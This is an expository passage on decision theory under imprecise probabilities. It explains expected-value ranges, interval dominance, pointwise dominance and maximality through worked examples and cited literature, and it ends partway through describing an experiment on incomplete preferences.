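# Ranking options under a set of probability functions: interval dominance, pointwise dominance and midpoints

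## Expected value when there is more than one probability function

The standard rule in decision theory for choosing among options with uncertain outcomes is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and take the option with the highest total, called its expected value. This requires a single probability for each possible outcome. Work on "imprecise probability" in statistics, philosophy and economics instead represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions. Each option then has one expected value for each function in the set, and it is no longer obvious when one option ranks above another.

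The ordinary case comes first. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a betting arrangement that yields $50 if it rains and loses $4 otherwise, offered to someone whose probability for rain is 20%. Its expected value is

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (−4) = 10 − 3.2 = 6.8.

The expected value of $6.80 is the average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Neither result is itself $6.80. Turning the arrangement down has an expected value of 0, so accepting is better under the standard rule.

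The states are a list of the ways the world could turn out. A probability function p gives each state a number that is zero or more, and the numbers add up to 1. An option A pays an amount A(s) in each state s, and its expected value under p, written E_p(A), is the sum of p(s) × A(s) over all the states. For simplicity, we assume throughout that each further unit of payoff is worth as much to the person as the last, and that choosing an option does not change the probabilities of the states.

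### Why use a set of functions

Some evidence clearly supports a particular probability. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, with no pattern to the results, then a probability near 0.83 for heads on the next toss is hard to dispute. Thin evidence can also support a particular probability. Elga's example is whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even, where 50% is plainly about right. It is harder to assign a probability when a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and the question is whether the next object will be toothpaste. There are no relevant statistics or symmetries to use, and 54% looks no better founded than 18% or 91%.

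Several philosophers and statisticians conclude that no single number is right here, even for someone with unlimited computing power and self-knowledge, because that person would have the same evidence about the bag. Isaac Levi, whom Elga quotes, held that a numerically definite judgement can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the evidence available. Elga argues against this view on the grounds that nobody has an acceptable account of how beliefs without definite probabilities should guide choice.

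Another argument for using sets of probability functions compares two coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) takes the example from the philosopher James Joyce. Someone knows that the first coin is fair and has seen about half of a hundred tosses land heads, but knows nothing about the second coin. A single probability function will most naturally give heads 0.5 for both coins, despite the very different evidence. With a set, heads gets the single value 0.5 for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of single functions can answer that their approach already captures the difference, because one more toss should barely change the first probability but should change the second a good deal. The encyclopedia entry grants this but objects that it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the first coin, since both bets still have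 the same expected value. This objection will persuade only someone who already finds that preference reasonable.

Under the "chance grounding thesis", which Mahtani discusses in *Imprecise Probabilities*, the set of probability functions should cover every chance that the evidence leaves open. A person who knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8 should then have functions across that whole range. Joyce's view is slightly less demanding, because it permits a probability of exactly 0.5 if the coin came from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads is paired with one equally biased towards tails. Philosophers also disagree about whether rationality ever requires a set, as Joyce thinks, or merely permits one.

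Sets of probability functions also have uses outside philosophy. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, starts from the observation that the evidence in an applied decision problem often narrows the probabilities only to a set. There is also some evidence that people's own beliefs take this form. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, inferred probability intervals from subjects' choices by matching bets on an event against bets on an urn for which subjects knew only the minimum shares of red and of blue balls. Most intervals had some width, and they were wider where subjects had less information.

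### Representor, profile and range

The set of probability functions that represents a person's beliefs, written P from here on, is called the person's *representor*, a term due to Bas van Fraassen. Levi calls it a "credal set", but *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) reserves that name for sets that are also convex and closed, two properties explained below. Mahtani, borrowing from Richard Bradley, pictures the set as a group of avatars, each with one complete and precise set of opinions. The person believes whatever all the avatars agree on and has no settled view where they disagree.

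Take a bet that pays 10 if some event occurs and nothing otherwise, and suppose that the probability of the event may be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. An avatar who gives the event probability p values the bet at 10p. Some of the values are:

| Probability of the event | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the bet | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The bet's *expected-value profile* is the full list of its expected values, one for each function in P. Here the list has infinitely many entries, all given by the formula 10p. The *range* is the interval from the lowest expected value to the highest, here 2 to 6. Its midpoint is 4, and its half-width, the distance from the midpoint to either end, is 2.

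### Why the extreme points are enough

The range of expected values is easy to find when there is one event and one interval of probabilities. Two properties of the problem keep it manageable when there are more states, even though P may then contain infinitely many functions that differ in the probabilities of several states at once.

A mixture of two probability functions p and q is a weighted average of them. It gives each state α times its probability under p plus (1 − α) times its probability under q, for some weight α between 0 and 1. A set is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members. Its *extreme points* are the members that are not mixtures of two other members. For example, the interval from 0.2 to 0.6 is convex, and its extreme points are 0.2 and 0.6.

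The other property is that expected value is linear in the probabilities. If r is the mixture of p and q with weight α, then

E_r(A) = α E_p(A) + (1 − α) E_q(A).

An option's expected value under a mixture of two probability functions lies between its expected values under those two functions. With finitely many states, every member of a closed convex set of probability functions is a mixture of extreme points, so the option's expected value under that member is a weighted average of its expected values at those points. The lowest and highest expected values over the whole set are therefore the lowest and highest at the extreme points.

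Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, uses a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. One option pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Its expected value is 0.28 × 3 + 0.72 × 2 = 2.28 at the lower extreme and 0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 2 = 2.70 at the upper extreme. These are the ends of its range, so no other probability function needs checking. With more states, the set may have more extreme points, but Škulj (2016), in *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions on finite probability spaces*, notes that a set defined by finitely many lower bounds on the expected values of options always has finitely many of them.

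The shortcut of checking only the endpoints depends on linearity. For example, a bet that pays 1 if an event occurs and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. If p ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, the variance is 0.16 at one end and 0.24 at the other, but it reaches 0.25 at p = 0.5.

Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, gives an example with three states, in which a flipped soup can may land top up, on its side, or upside down. The representor has the six extreme points below. The last column adds the expected value of a bet that wins 1 if the can lands on its side and loses 1 if it lands upside down.

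| Function | Top up | Side | Upside down | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| p₂ | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| p₃ | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| p₄ | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| p₅ | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| p₆ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

The range of the bet is −0.25 to 0.45. A smaller representor whose only extreme points are p₂, p₄ and p₆ has the same lowest and highest probabilities for each single outcome: 0.15 and 0.50 for top up, 0.25 and 0.60 for the side, and 0.15 and 0.50 for upside down. But it leaves out p₃, so the range of the bet shrinks to −0.25 to 0.35. Working out the range of every option therefore requires the set of functions itself, not just an interval of probabilities for each outcome.

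Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person's representor has to be convex. Levi thought it does, but mixing functions can destroy agreement between them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with numbers. If two functions both treat X and Y as independent, and one gives each a probability of 1/3 while the other gives each 2/3, their equal mixture gives "X and Y" a probability of 5/18, whereas independence would need 1/4. Someone who is sure that X and Y are independent will not want that mixture in the set. The dispute makes no difference to ranges, because adding all the mixtures to a set leaves its lowest and highest expected values unchanged, as *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) records. A representor with just two functions, 0.2 and 0.6, gives the bet that pays 10 the same range of 2 to 6, though its profile now has only two entries.

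### Closed and non-closed sets

A set is *closed* if it contains its boundary. The interval from 0.2 to 0.6 is closed if it includes both 0.2 and 0.6. If it leaves out 0.2, it is not closed, because it contains 0.21, 0.201 and 0.2001 but not 0.2, the number they approach.

If P is closed and there are finitely many states, some member of P gives the lowest expected value and some member gives the highest. If P is not closed, the expected values may approach the ends of the range without reaching them. With hollow circles at both ends, the bet that pays 10 still has the range 2 to 6, but every function in the set gives it an expected value above 2. With solid dots, one function gives it exactly 2. The distinction is easy to overlook. Mahtani gives an agent a credence in rain of (0.4, 0.8), in the round brackets that usually mark an interval without its ends, and offers the agent a bet that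 costs £5 and returns £10 if it rains. Mahtani computes the lowest expected value as −1, from the avatar whose credence is 0.4. If the brackets have their usual meaning, no avatar has a credence of exactly 0.4, and the expected values approach −1 without reaching it.

Ordinary judgements can produce non-closed sets of probability functions. In an example from *Evenly Convex Credal Sets* (Cozman 2017), a person judges an event to be more likely than not and at most two-thirds likely, so the set of probabilities for that event excludes 1/2 but includes 2/3. Whether a theory allows non-closed sets also depends on which preference relation it treats as basic. According to *The shape of incomplete preferences*, closed sets come from starting with "at least as good as" and adding a strong continuity assumption, while Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane start with strict preference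 and so allow open sets.

### What a range leaves out

Suppose nothing is known about an event, so its probability p may be anything from 0 to 1. Option A wins 1 if the event occurs and loses 1 if it does not. Option B is a second bet with the same payoffs. Option C loses 1 if the event occurs and wins 1 if it does not.

| Probability of the event | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
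| Option A | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Option B | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Option C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

All three options have the range −1 to 1. A and B are equal on every function in P, so every avatar ranks them equally. An avatar who is certain of the event puts A ahead of C by 2, and one who is certain that it will not occur puts C ahead by 2, the largest gap possible with this range. The profiles show this difference between the pair A and B and the pair A and C, but the ranges do not.

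They differ in which function yields each value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the set of each option's expected values over P, and warns that this set may not fully represent a person's attitude to the option. The warning applies here because A and C also have the same set of values, every number from −1 to 1. A profile therefore has to list the values function by function.

The same thing happens in an example from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet that pays 1 on blue and a bet that pays 1 on yellow both have expected values that range from 0 to 2/3. But the two values add up to exactly 2/3 under every probability function, so when one is higher, the other is lower by the same amount.

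Abdellaoui and colleagues acknowledge that intervals carry less information than sets of probability functions, but defend them as often sufficient in applications and easier to communicate. Elga, who has no stake in defending imprecise probabilities, calls the version with sets superior to the version with intervals.

Three rules rank options using different facts about their expected values. *Interval dominance* ranks A above B when A's lowest expected value is higher than B's highest. *Pointwise dominance*, in its strict form, ranks A above B when A has the higher expected value on every function in P. *Midpoint ranking* ranks A above B when the midpoint of A's range of expected values is higher than the midpoint of B's.

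## Interval dominance: one range lies wholly above another

In symbols, interval dominance ranks option A above option B when

min E_p(A) > max E_q(B),

where p and q each run over every function in P. There are two letters because the function that is worst for A may differ from the one that is best for B. An option with the range 5 to 8 dominates one with the range 1 to 4. Ranges of 4 to 8 and 1 to 4 touch, so neither option dominates the other. If P is not closed, the ends of the ranges take the place of the minimum and the maximum.

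Troffaes refers readers to a 2003 article on diagnosing dementia by Marco Zaffalon, Keith Wesnes and Orlando Petrini, but only for "a brief discussion and references" on this rule, which is older than the article. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, credit the philosopher Henry Kyburg with proposing it in 1983, and trace its structure to the "interval orders" that Peter Fishburn studied in the early 1970s. Kyburg also co-wrote *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (Loui, Feldman and Kyburg, 2013), which describes the rule as the natural way to order options whose expected values are intervals. That paper dates from the mid-1980s, and 2013 is the date of the online copy.

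### Which pairs the rule ranks

Interval dominance is transitive. Suppose A dominates B and B dominates C. Then A's lowest value is above B's highest, B's highest is at least as high as B's lowest, and B's lowest is above C's highest. So A's lowest value is above C's highest, and A dominates C.

Interval dominance does not rank two options whose ranges overlap, but this does not mean that they are equally good. Suppose A ranges from 4 to 6, B from 2 to 5 and C from 1 to 3. A and B overlap, and so do B and C, but A dominates C. If unranked options were equally good, A and C would both be as good as B, and therefore as good as each other.

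Loui and colleagues propose dealing with overlaps by narrowing the ranges. In their example, someone finds a berry. Eating it is worth 10 if it is good and −30 if it is bad, while leaving it is worth −10 if the person later gets hungry and 0 otherwise. The person has eaten four such berries, all good, and got hungry on 3 of 14 earlier trips. At 99% confidence, the probability that the berry is good lies between 0.35 and 1, and the probability of hunger between 0 and 0.55. The expected value of eating the berry then ranges from −16 to 10 and that of leaving it from −5.5 to 0, so the ranges overlap and neither option dominates. At 75% confidence, the probabilities narrow to between 0.75 and 1 for a good berry and between 0.15 and 0.30 for hunger. Eating now ranges from 0 to 10 and leaving from −3 to −1.5, so eating dominates.

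Loui and colleagues would act on the highest confidence level at which the intervals rank the options, as long as the risk of error at that level is tolerable. But a 75% interval misses the true frequency much more often than a 99% interval does, so the strength of the ranking depends on how well accepting that risk can be justified.

### Subtracting one range from another

Interval dominance is a statement about the difference between two ranges. To subtract the range b₁ to b₂ from the range a₁ to a₂, take opposite ends:

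lowest difference = a₁ − b₂, highest difference = a₂ − b₁.

A dominates B exactly when this whole interval lies above zero, because a₁ − b₂ > 0 is just the definition of the rule.

Taking opposite ends assumes that the two expected values can vary independently, which is often false. Let B be the bet from the previous section that pays 10 if an event occurs, where the event's probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Let A be the same bet plus an extra payment of 1 whatever happens. B ranges from 2 to 6 and A from 3 to 7, so the calculated difference between A and B ranges from −3 to 5, even though A is better by exactly 1 on every function in P. The −3 comes from valuing A at a probability of 0.2 and B at a probability of 0.6, and no avatar holds both opinions. Subtracting B's range from itself gives −4 to 4 for the same reason. A would interval-dominate B only if the extra payment were more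 than 4, the width of B's range.

Troffaes uses the fact that the lowest value of A − B over P is never below A's lowest value minus B's highest. Subtracting ranges can therefore understate A's smallest advantage over B but never overstate it, so interval dominance implies pointwise dominance.

Sometimes the two values vary separately. Suppose A and B are bets on different events, and P contains every combination of the probabilities allowed for each. Some function in P then gives A its lowest value and B its highest, so subtracting B's highest value from A's lowest gives the exact minimum of A's value minus B's.

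### Filtering a menu

With more than two options, we can compute each option's range, find the highest lower end, and discard every option whose upper end is below it. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, show that this gives the same result as comparing every pair. If an option dominates D, its lower end is above D's upper end, so the highest lower end must be too. The option with the highest lower end is never discarded, so at least one option always remains.

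Their example has three states, with probabilities of 0.10 to 0.35, 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.35 to 0.65.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Range of expected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3.30 to 5.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 4.30 to 6.45 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 to 5.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4.20 to 4.70 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4.15 to 5.10 |

The highest lower end is 5, from option 3. Only option 4 has an upper end below 5, so the other four survive.

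Troffaes objects that the surviving set is "arguably too large". For example, it includes option 5, even though option 2 is worth more under every function in P. The difference is smallest when the three probabilities are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, where option 2 is worth 4.30 and option 5 is worth 4.25. Maximality, which discards every option that another pointwise dominates, therefore also removes option 5.

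Interval dominance takes less computation than pointwise dominance. Finding one end of a range means solving a linear program, which minimises or maximises a sum subject to linear constraints. For n options, interval dominance requires finding n lower ends and then n − 1 upper ends, or 2n − 1 programs in total. Testing every ordered pair for pointwise dominance takes up to n² − n programs. With 256 options, interval dominance takes 511 programs and pointwise dominance takes up to 65,280.

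Troffaes therefore suggested using interval dominance as a first filter, even for someone who intends to apply maximality. The filter never removes an option that maximality would keep. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, tested whether filtering first saves time. They generated menus of 16, 64 and 256 options, with 4 or 64 states, and ran each setting 100 times. To control how many options each rule would keep, they drew payoffs at random between 0 and 1 and then subtracted a constant from each option. If the constant is small enough, the option survives both rules. If it is larger, another option pointwise dominates this one, but it still passes the filter. If it is larger still, the option fails the filter too. In the menus where the two rules differed most, maximality kept one option and interval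 dominance kept all 256.

Whether filtering first helped depended on the algorithm that followed. It sped up a method by Jansen, Augustin and Schollmeyer that solves one large program for each option, because that program grows with the number of options. It slowed down two methods that solve many small programs for pairs of options. These were already an order of magnitude faster than the large-program method. A new algorithm without the filter was the fastest in every setting.

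The new algorithm picks one function in P and sorts the options by their expected values on it. Only an option higher in this order can pointwise dominate a given option, so half of the comparisons are unnecessary. If a single option dominates all the others, a menu of 256 options takes 255 programs, fewer than the filter alone needs. A pairwise test also needs only the sign of a difference, so its computation can stop early, while the filter has to find the actual lower ends of the ranges. Nakharutai and colleagues note that better stopping rules might still make the filter worthwhile. But on their results, speed is a weak reason to start with interval dominance.

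### Choices in sequence

Troffaes's other reservation is that, in problems with several choices in a row, dynamic programming does not reliably find the plans that survive interval dominance. This method works backwards from the last choice and discards inferior options at each stage, which can save an exponential amount of work.

Suppose an event has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. If it occurs, a person then chooses between a sure 2 and a sure 1, and otherwise they get 0. At the point of choice, the sure 2 dominates, so a person reasoning backwards rules out the sure 1. At the start, however, the plan to take 2 has an expected value between 0.2 and 0.6, and the plan to take 1 has an expected value between 0.1 and 0.3. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance rules out neither plan.

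The error here comes from comparing the ranges of whole plans, since taking 1 is worth half as much as taking 2 on every function in P. Kikuti and colleagues construct a similar conflict with four uncertain events. They add that the conflict is avoided by maximality and by E-admissibility, which keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one function. Under both rules, working backwards leads to the same plans as comparing whole plans at the start.

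### When a person has only the ranges

Echenique and colleagues defend interval dominance as a model of someone who knows how well each option might do but not how the results depend on the state of the world. They compare this person to the ancient Romans, who added wine to water for sanitary reasons without knowing about micro-organisms. Such a person cannot compare the options under each probability function, but can still tell when one option's range lies wholly above another's.

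A "twofold" preference can use a different set of probability functions for each side of the comparison. A ranks above B when A's lowest expected value over a set C is higher than B's highest over a set D, where C and D have at least one function in common. For example, a cautious doctor might judge a new treatment using a wider set of functions than she uses for the current treatment. Interval dominance is the case where C and D are the same set.

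They prove that a preference has this form exactly when it satisfies seven axioms, which amount to the following:

- The ranking is transitive, and sure outcomes are all comparable with one another.
- Small changes in a mixture of options do not overturn a strict ranking.
- Mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, does not change how they rank.
- If two options are both better than a sure outcome, so is any mixture of them, and likewise if both are worse.
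- If a person can rank neither A nor B against some sure outcome, that person cannot rank A against B.
- Two options that are equally good in every state compare in the same way with any sure outcome.
- A sure outcome that is better than everything an option could yield ranks above that option, and one that is worse than everything it could yield ranks below it.

The fifth axiom is the distinctive one. If A dominates B, any sure amount in the gap between their ranges ranks below A and above B, so a person who prefers A can always justify the choice by naming such an amount. If the two ranges overlap, a sure payment of a value they share is unranked against both options.

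The last two axioms replace a stronger and more familiar requirement, that an option with a better outcome in every state must rank higher. Interval dominance violates this requirement. Suppose A pays 3 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, B pays 2 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and nothing is known about the chance of rain. A's expected value ranges from 1 to 3 and B's from 0 to 2. Because these ranges overlap, the two options are unranked, even though A pays 1 more in either case. Echenique and colleagues prove that a twofold preference can meet the stronger requirement only if it reduces to ordinary expected value with a single probability function.

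This defence applies only to people who have nothing but the ranges. Someone who calculates both ranges from the same P already has the information to compare the options function by function. It could apply if, say, two advisers each report the range for one project and neither explains which assumptions lead to which value.

### Obvious dominance in auctions

Experimental evidence supports a similar idea in game theory. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, calls a strategy "obviously dominant" if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative, judged from the first point where the two strategies call for different actions. As Echenique and colleagues observe, this is essentially interval dominance when P contains every probability function, since each range then runs from the worst possible payoff to the best. One difference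 is that Li's definition allows ties. Li proves that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that people can recognise as dominant without comparing outcomes case by case.

Li (2024) explains the idea in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* with a bidder who values an object at $40. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Raising the bid from $40 to $50 matters only if the highest rival bid is between the two, and then the bidder wins at a price above $40, so bidding $40 is never worse. But the ranges of payoffs overlap, because a bid of $40 may lose and yield nothing, while a bid of $50 may win at a very low price. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. If the price has reached $30, staying in until $40 is obviously dominant, because quitting yields 0 for certain and staying in never yields less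 than 0.

In theory, the two auction formats, ascending and sealed-bid, should lead to the same bids. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin tested this in 1987 by having subjects play 30 rounds of one format or the other. If everyone bids truthfully, the price equals the second-highest value. Li reports that the price equaled that value in 76% of the ascending auctions and in no more than 20% of the sealed-bid ones. In Li's own experiment, which compared three pairs of games, subjects chose the dominant strategy significantly more often when it was obviously dominant. The difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

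The two auctions differ in other ways, so these results do not establish that people compare worst cases with best cases. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) describes a later experiment in which some subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising clock determine the outcome. Truthful bidding is not obviously dominant in this format, yet the clock alone removed about half of the difference in bidding errors between the two standard auctions. Letting subjects bid live, the feature that makes truthful bidding obviously dominant, accounted for a further 12% of the difference, which was not statistically significant. Showing them when rivals dropped out accounted for almost 40%.

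Zhang also gives an easy game in which the best strategy is not obviously dominant. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number plus 11 times the other player's. Picking 10 always gives a player 1 more than picking 9. But the payoffs from picking 10 range from 10 to 120, and those from picking 9 range from 9 to 119. Because these ranges overlap, comparing them does not rank the two choices.

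## Pointwise dominance: better on every function in the set

Interval dominance can fail to rank two options even when one of them is better whatever the right probabilities are. Pointwise dominance ranks these pairs, because it compares the options on one function at a time. Suppose P contains three functions, and two options have these expected values:

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Range |
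|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 51 | 101 | 1 to 101 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 to 100 |
| A minus B | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

The ranges overlap from 1 to 100, so interval dominance does not rank A and B. But A is better by exactly 1 on all three functions, so it pointwise dominates B. A would need a lead of more than 100 for interval dominance to rank it above B.

Pairs like this are common, because alternatives often share a large uncertain part. The value of two job offers from the same start-up may depend on whether the company survives, and one offer may include a slightly larger signing bonus. Someone with no idea of the company's prospects still has a clear reason to take the offer with the larger bonus.

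### Strict and weak versions

A *strictly* dominates B when E_p(A) > E_p(B) for every p in P. A *weakly* dominates B when E_p(A) ≥ E_p(B) for every p in P and E_p(A) > E_p(B) for at least one.

To test for either, we can treat the difference between the options as a third option, A − B, whose value in each state s is A(s) − B(s). Its expected value under p is E_p(A) − E_p(B). If the set is closed and convex, we can find the lowest expected value of A − B by checking only the extreme points, as with any other option.

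Wheeler's soup can example from the first section has a set of probability functions with six extreme points. Let A pay 2 if the can lands top up, 5 if it lands on its side and 1 if it lands upside down, and let B pay 2, 3 and 2 for the same outcomes. Then A − B pays 0, 2 and −1.

| Function | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 2.50 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| p₂ | 2.90 | 2.35 | 0.55 |
| p₃ | 3.65 | 2.60 | 1.05 |
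| p₄ | 3.55 | 2.60 | 0.95 |
| p₅ | 2.55 | 2.35 | 0.20 |
| p₆ | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |

The lowest difference is 0, at p₆, so A dominates B weakly but not strictly. If A paid 0.01 more in every state, it would dominate B strictly.

When P is closed, A strictly dominates B exactly when the lowest difference is above 0. When P is not closed and the differences have a lower limit of 0, A may or may not strictly dominate B. For example, suppose a bet pays 10 on an event whose probability can be any value above 0.2 and up to 0.6. The bet strictly dominates a sure 2, even though its lead can be as small as we like. If we add a function that gives the event probability 0.2, the bet only weakly dominates the sure 2.

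*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) uses the strict version. So does Anthony DiGiovanni's series of essays on altruism under deep uncertainty, which critics discussed in the Effective Altruism Forum's online *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). But *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues 2025), which DiGiovanni co-wrote, uses the weak version, which counts A as at least as good as B when A is no lower on any function, and as equally good when the two are level on all of them.

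The choice of version matters when there are ties. Suppose A's value ranges from 0 to 1,000,000 across P, the alternative is a sure 0, and only one function in P gives A the value 0. The strict version leaves the two unranked, while the weak version ranks A higher. The weak version looks better here, since no function in P gives A a lower value than the alternative. But the strict version has the advantage that its rankings still hold after small changes to a closed set. If A's smallest lead is above 0, A will also lead on every function in a slightly larger set, but if A ties on some function, the larger set may include one on which A loses.

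### Maximality

*Maximality* adds two claims to the definition of dominance. One is that a person should prefer A to B if and only if A pointwise dominates B. The other is that an option is permissible as long as no other option on the menu dominates it.

Kollin and colleagues take the choice rule from the economist Amartya Sen, who distinguished a "maximal" option, which no alternative beats, from an "optimal" one, which is at least as good as every alternative. The two coincide if a person can compare every pair of options. If some pairs are unranked, a menu may have no optimal option, but a finite menu always has a maximal one. The statistician Peter Walley applied the idea to sets of probability functions in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. In economics, the same ranking goes back to Truman Bewley, whose model circulated from 1986 and appeared in a journal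 in 2002. Bewley added that, by default, a person who cannot rank a new option against the status quo keeps the status quo. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) regard Bewley's model as the main theory of preferences that have gaps because beliefs are imprecise.

Kollin and colleagues argue that anyone who judges options only by their consequences and accepts the ranking should also accept the choice rule. A narrower rule would forbid an option even though no other available option was better.

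Under maximality, adding an option to a menu can make one permissible option impermissible while leaving another permissible. Suppose P has two functions, on which A is worth 2 and 0, B is worth 0 and 2, and C is worth 3 and 1. If only A and B are available, neither dominates the other, so both are permissible. If C is added, it dominates A but not B, so only A becomes impermissible. Mogensen notes that this violates a principle of Sen's, on which two options that are both permissible in a small menu should either both be permissible or both be impermissible in a larger one. The violation seems harmless, because C is better than A on both functions but better than B on only one. Mogensen regards it as a fault that maximality can also permit an option that doesn't have the highest expected value on any function, which E-admissibility rules out.

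### What the rule gets right

Maximality's main attraction is that it does not add preferences that the evidence fails to support. Mogensen quotes Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele's remark that the rule "does not contrive a preference between incommensurable options where there is none". If we add rankings to those that pointwise dominance gives, we will sometimes rank A above B even though A is not better than B on some function in P that fits the evidence.

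The rule resembles a theory of vague language called supervaluationism. "Tall" has no exact cut-off, but there are many acceptable ways to draw one. Supervaluationists say that "Sam is tall" is true if it is true on all of these cut-offs, false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. Kollin and colleagues treat each function in P as one way of making a person's beliefs exact. If A is better than B under a single function when A has the higher expected value, then A is determinately better when it has the higher expected value under every function in P. Mogensen does not go as far as adopting this as a theory of meaning, and takes "the person prefers A to B" to be false, rather than indeterminate, when the functions disagree.

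Both papers apply the rule to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, at about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The nets look much better on direct effects alone, but indirect effects make the comparison less clear. Saving lives may raise or lower the later population, and a larger population may bring more innovation or more environmental damage.

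Kollin and colleagues put made-up numbers on this. The direct benefit is 10 for the nets and 1 for the wish. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they do not. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 after a donation to Make-A-Wish but anything from 0.3 to 0.8 after a donation for nets. (Unlike in our other examples, the choice affects the probabilities here.) The wish is then worth

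1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6.

If the probability after the other donation is p, the nets are worth 10 − 100p + 50(1 − p) = 60 − 150p, which ranges from −60 to 15. The nets are better only if p is below 0.36. Neither option dominates the other, so maximality permits both.

A *sweetening* is an improvement by the same amount on every function, and a small one can leave two options unranked. The nets' lead over the wish ranges from −66 to 9. If the nets became better by 1, their lead would range from −65 to 10, and the two options would still be unranked. To strictly dominate, the nets would have to improve by more than 66, or the wish by more than 9. As with interval dominance, unranked options are not equally good, because if they were, any improvement to either would settle the choice.

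This fits how people treat some hard comparisons. An extra $50 of annual salary probably won't settle the choice for someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician. DiGiovanni's example is an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which nearly 34,000 people had signed. Someone with no idea whether a pause would do more good than harm might learn that the total had risen to 40,000. That is some evidence in favour of a pause, but the person need not now prefer one. They have still taken the evidence into account, because every function in P shifts a little.

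### Two bets in a row

Leaving options unranked can be costly when choices come in sequence. Mogensen discusses a problem of Elga's, which we illustrate with our own figures. Suppose the probability of some claim lies between 0.1 and 0.8. One bet wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Another wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. But the expected value of the first bet ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of the second from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality therefore permits a person who considers each bet separately to decline both and miss the guaranteed $5.

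A person who compares whole plans at the start avoids this, because accepting both bets dominates declining both. But they could still end up declining both if they decline the first, intending to accept the second, and then consider the second afresh, since declining it is then permissible. Mogensen observes that to criticise such a person, we must deny that a sequence of individually rational choices is always rational. That seems acceptable, because people often have good reason to follow through on a plan even when no single step requires it.

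Mogensen also compares maximality with Γ-maximin, which picks the option with the highest minimum expected value. Γ-maximin handles the two bets well if the person reasons backwards from the last choice, but it requires people to act as if the worst estimate for each option were correct. Mogensen finds faults in every rule and concludes only that maximality is too plausible to rule out.

### Can people fail to rank options?

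Maximality assumes that a person can be unable to rank two options and still not be indifferent between them. This is hard to detect from choices alone, because a person who has to choose will pick one option even if they can't rank them. Halevy and colleagues designed an experiment to detect it.

The subjects were 218 undergraduates at the University of Toronto. In each of 12 rounds, a subject saw two shapes and considered bets on which had the larger area. The prize was 30 Canadian dollars, and everyone prefers winning to not winning, so any difficulty in ranking the bets had to come from uncertainty about the shapes. Each round had three questions. One asked how high a lottery's chance of winning would have to be for the subject to take it over a bet on the left shape, and another asked the same about the right shape. Subjects could answer these two with a single probability or an interval.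 If the lottery's chance of winning fell inside the interval, the subject received the bet or the lottery with equal probability. The remaining question asked the subject to choose between the two bets or mix them in any proportion.

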